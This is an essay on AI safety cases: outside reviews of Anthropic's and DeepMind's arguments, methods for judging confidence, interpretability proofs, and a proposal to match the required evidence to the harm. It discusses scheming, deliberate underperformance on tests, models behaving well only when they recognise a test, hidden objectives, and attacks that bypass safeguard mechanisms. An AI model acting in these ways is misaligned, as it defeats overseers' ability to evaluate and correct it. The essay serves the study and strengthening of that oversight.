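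METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

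Limited capability is a good reason to call a model safe, but it stops holding as models improve. The safety argument may fail even if a safeguard works as before, because the model can now do something new. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about AI that automates research. METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

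Outside review can change a safety argument before it becomes routine. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of one section of Anthropic's February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the second version.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. A six-person team spent about four person-months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised DeepMind for publishing a clear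 argument and its tests, but found problems in both steps of the argument.

Their objection to the first half is that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but the estimated CrowdStrike loss is above it.

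On the second half, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not show these abilities reliably in DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not shown that Gemini was performing at its best, and a model that deliberately underperforms would produce the same results. The reviewers added that behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision.

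OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Whether this improves on earlier practice will depend on what the company accepts as evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warns that talk of verifying safety cases is premature, because companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

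### Looking for reasons to doubt

The team that examined DeepMind's argument used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its central idea is the defeater, a reason why an argument might fail. Developers and outside critics search for defeaters at every step. They then change the system, repair the argument, or record the doubt as a remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. DeepMind had listed several defeaters but had not estimated their size or explained why it could accept them.

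Assurance 2.0 also weighs evidence by comparing how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test for it 95% of the time, while a model with the ability fails 50% of the time, because it hides the ability or the test does not bring it out. A failed test then favours the claim of inability by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Someone who began with even odds should now be about 66% confident that the model lacks the ability.

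Now suppose an intervention on the model's activations shows that it was very probably not holding back, which lowers the 50% to 5%. The ratio rises to 19 and confidence to 95%, with no change in the test score. These numbers are invented, and the DeepMind reviewers avoided giving any because they found such estimates too subjective. But the example shows how evidence about a mechanism can reduce the chance that a good result was obtained for the wrong reason.

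Confidence also falls as an argument gets longer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment had to be right, so a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With fifty components, the same confidence in each would give only about 70% overall.

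Separate arguments for the same claim can help if, as with combined filters, they do not fail together. An attack test and an experiment on a mechanism could pair well because they tend to fail for different reasons. But if researchers use the same narrow set of requests for both, they may miss the same attack in both.

### The critique from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of York, argues that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice. Safety engineers start a case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern a finished model that is about to go on sale. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. According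 to the paper, the usual argument for AI is closer to saying that a model is safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it.

They recommend that developers begin with hazards, or potential sources of harm. A developer should remove a hazard where possible, reduce the risk where it can't, and name someone who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. If the hazard is a model's knowledge of weapons, this would include decisions about training data as well as later safeguards. Without such a process, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries that writing a case encourages developers to argue for a conclusion when they should be collecting evidence.

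The York critique does not lead directly to a demand for mechanisms. In its example, a developer addresses the risk of weapons knowledge with training based on human feedback and then with deliberative alignment. A record of these decisions would show that the developer had thought about the hazard at each stage, but experiments would be needed to show that either method works for the reason given.

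### Making understanding assessable

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) focuses on the people who approve a release. A well-made safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system. This is less certain when the writers work under time pressure or let an AI system write coherent-sounding documents.

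Under their proposal, an organisation would write down what a decision-maker needs to understand: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why people frame it as they do. The organisation would also have to show that the argument is coherent and based on facts, that it agrees with outside knowledge or explains why not, and that its simplifications are accurate enough for the purpose. The decision-maker would then sign a personal statement, supported by evidence that they can explain the matter, reason about it, predict what would happen in new circumstances, and challenge and revise the argument. The statement would also list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

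The researchers tried this on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Working through the requirements led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish understanding from good preparation.

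The proposal would make a missing mechanism hard to overlook, though it does not require one. An examiner of the shop's assistant could ask which parts of the safety argument will still hold after the next round of training. A manager who has only an attack success rate would need a new test to answer. Companies that buy models have an even harder task because, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note, developers do not currently supply safety cases for the model as a component.

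### Proofs about what a model does

The most demanding kind of explanation is a proof about a model's behaviour that uses an account of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this for small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can check them all, which proves how accurate the model is without explaining how it works. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible inputs of 100 tokens, which is too many to check.

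A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the weights. For example, if researchers can show that the model always attends more to larger numbers, they can cover many inputs in one step. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and with a more accurate account of the mechanism, they could prove a higher minimum accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Each step of the proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors, and the allowances add up until the proven minimum accuracy is too low to be informative.

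A less strict approach is to estimate the frequency of failures too rare to appear in a test. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024), tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Some methods extrapolated from the model's activations, while others searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely. Both did better than random sampling, but even in these very small models, searching was more accurate than extrapolating from activations.

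These models are tiny compared with commercial ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also doubts that formal methods will work for general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long found these methods impractical even for much simpler software. For now, proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model, as in the agent designs that restrict what planted text can do.

### How to judge a claim about a mechanism

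A safety case that relies on a mechanism needs more evidence for it than a convincing picture of the model's internals. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports growing agreement that claims about mechanisms should be falsifiable and reproducible. For a safeguard, the basic checks are a prediction written down in advance, interventions to weaken and to strengthen the safeguard, and a comparison of those interventions with random changes of the same size.

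These results should also hold for requests, languages and attacks that weren't used to find the mechanism. The size of the effect also matters, because if removing a direction eliminates only 80% of refusals, the other 20% depend on something else, which the safety case has to explain.

A defender also needs a test that a scientist studying the same model might leave out, in which someone who knows the mechanism tries to get a harmful answer without triggering it. JBShield, which looks for two directions in a model's activations, failed this test. If such an attack succeeds, the mechanism may still be real, but the safety claim does not follow from it.

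Finally, researchers should repeat the main interventions after each round of training that could have moved or replaced the mechanism, which takes less work than finding it again.

### Should developers have to understand their models?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not depend on very powerful AI systems while ignorant of how they work. A model that has learned to deceive would try to look safe in tests, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of safety as models become more capable. Amodei also expected that looking inside models would let developers block whole classes of jailbreaks and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has. He compared the goal to a brain scan and wanted tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems.

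An experiment at Anthropic gives this position some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, failed. But the successful teams also searched the training data, so the experiment does not show how much examining the model's internals helped.

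Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability tools will ever be reliable enough to rule out deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he points out that current methods leave part of every model unexplained, and a hidden aim could be in that part. Researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether there is none or they missed it. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, so Nanda wants developers to combine them with interpretability and other safeguards. A deceptive model would then have to get past several imperfect checks. In a later essay, Nanda and colleagues recommend giving up on complete explanations and working on problems where researchers can measure whether interpretability helped.

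The probes in Anthropic's filters are an example of this practical approach. They make monitoring much cheaper, even though nobody has shown exactly what they detect. A rule against unexplained safeguards would remove them and leave users less protected.

A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. A manager who knows that a safeguard is unexplained may keep monitoring it closely, but may monitor it less after reading that researchers have found the mechanism. Requiring an explanation could make this more likely, because a developer that needs an explanation to release a product has a reason to accept a weak one.

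Waiting for explanations also has drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. Shah and colleagues thought such systems might arrive by 2030, and that methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready by then. They therefore chose safeguards that have "rough edges" but that developers can quickly add to current models. If only the most careful developers wait, users may also turn to models with weaker safeguards.

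The last point is weaker if developers slow down together. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in 2026 to improve safety, and that some industry leaders now want to slow AI development more generally. A delay of a few months could be enough to test the mechanism of one safeguard, though it would not produce a full account of a large model.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei asked for tools that find most problems, not a complete explanation of every model, and Nanda supports using internal evidence wherever it helps. Nanda's objection is strongest against claims that something is absent, such as that a model has no hidden aims. It is weaker against claims about which part of a model a safeguard depends on, because researchers can change that part and test their prediction. A safety case could therefore require tested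 mechanisms for particular safeguards without requiring anyone to understand the whole model.

### One claim at four grades

The table gives the claim about the shop's assistant at each of the four grades of explanation. The examples and the standard proposed after them are this reference's synthesis, not an established rule.

| Grade | What the developer can say | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
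| Observation | In 3,000 attempts, including adaptive ones, the assistant never disclosed another customer's address. | A kind of attack that the testers did not try |
| Rationale | It also received training to check whose data a request concerns, which should protect against new attacks. | Evidence that it learned something simpler, such as refusing certain phrases |
| Tested mechanism | It withholds an address when an internal signal marks the data as someone else's. Removing the signal causes disclosures, restoring it stops them, and attackers who knew this found no way around it. | An attack that suppresses or bypasses the signal, or later training that changes it |
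| Guarantee by construction | The software gives the assistant only the records of the customer who has logged in, so it has no other address to disclose. | A stolen account, a faulty login check, or an address in the training data or another customer's order notes |

The guarantee is probably the easiest of the four to maintain, because engineers can check a database permission with much less work than a neural network. Developers should look for such a design before they spend months on interpretability.

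The rationale adds little evidence to the observation. It is still worth writing down, because testers can use it to decide what to look for. If the assistant really checks whose data a request concerns, it should withhold an address even when the request contains none of the usual suspicious phrases. But a developer should not be able to meet a stricter standard by adding a plausible rationale to the same test results.

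### Matching the grade to the harm

Safety engineers require more rigorous work where failure would be worse. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which specify how much a system must reduce a risk, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests developing similar standards for AI. The level of explanation required should depend on how long a failure could continue as well as how severe it is, because a serious failure that a developer can quickly stop may do less damage than a minor one that continues for a year.

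If a failure causes harm at a steady rate h, and the developer needs d days to notice it and r days to repair it, the total harm is h × (d + r). If a fault costs customers $5,000 a day and takes ten days to notice and four to repair, they lose $70,000. The formula gives no useful limit on the harm when a single failure is catastrophic or when no repair is possible.

| If the safeguard fails | Example | Evidence to require |
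|---|---|---|
| The harm is small and the developer can repair it quickly | A shop's assistant refuses harmless questions | Observation, with continued monitoring |
| The harm is severe but slow, and the developer can restrict access | A novice needs months of help with a weapon | Observation from strong adaptive tests, a rehearsed response, and internal evidence that the model behaves in tests as it does in use |
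| The harm is severe and immediate or irreversible | An agent can shut down a power grid | A guarantee that blocks the action, or a tested mechanism together with independent safeguards |
| The developer cannot withdraw the model | Anyone can download the weights | Strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, including after retraining |

London's argument from medicine applies to the first row, where asking for a mechanism would waste effort that could go into finding and fixing faults.

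The second row follows the example by Clymer and colleagues, with one addition. Their argument holds even if nobody can explain how the filter works, because the developer has time to respond when it fails. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, however, the estimate of risk was wrong from the beginning and the argument no longer holds. A developer with limited time for interpretability should therefore examine whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test before trying to explain the filter.

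In the third row, there would be no time to respond, because the damage would be done before anyone noticed that an agent had shut down the grid. A developer could remove the agent's ability to send the command, or require a person to approve the exact command, and then the safety claim would depend mainly on ordinary software. If the agent must be able to act by itself, a low attack success rate is not enough, because attackers need to succeed only once. A tested mechanism is better, but it can still be incomplete, so it should not be the only protection.

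Models with published weights are the hardest case, because an attacker can alter any mechanism inside them. The developer has to show that the model never had the dangerous ability, or that restoring it would take about as much effort as teaching it from scratch. Training on filtered data comes closest to meeting this requirement, though researchers have tested it mainly in small models.

Probably no developer of a leading model could currently meet the standard in the third row for a general-purpose agent, but a developer can often restrict how the model is used instead of explaining it better. It can take away a tool, slow down an action, limit access to vetted users or keep a person in charge of the final step. Each restriction makes the harm smaller, slower or easier to reverse, so weaker evidence is enough. The restrictions also make the product less useful, and the developer can weigh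 that loss against the effort of finding a mechanism.

Another objection is that a developer can skip the explanation by arguing that its model is not capable enough to cause severe harm. This argument is legitimate, and it is largely why METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. But a claim of inability based on tests is only an observation. The developer should state in advance which test result would invalidate the claim, and start work on the explanation it would then need before a new model produces that result.
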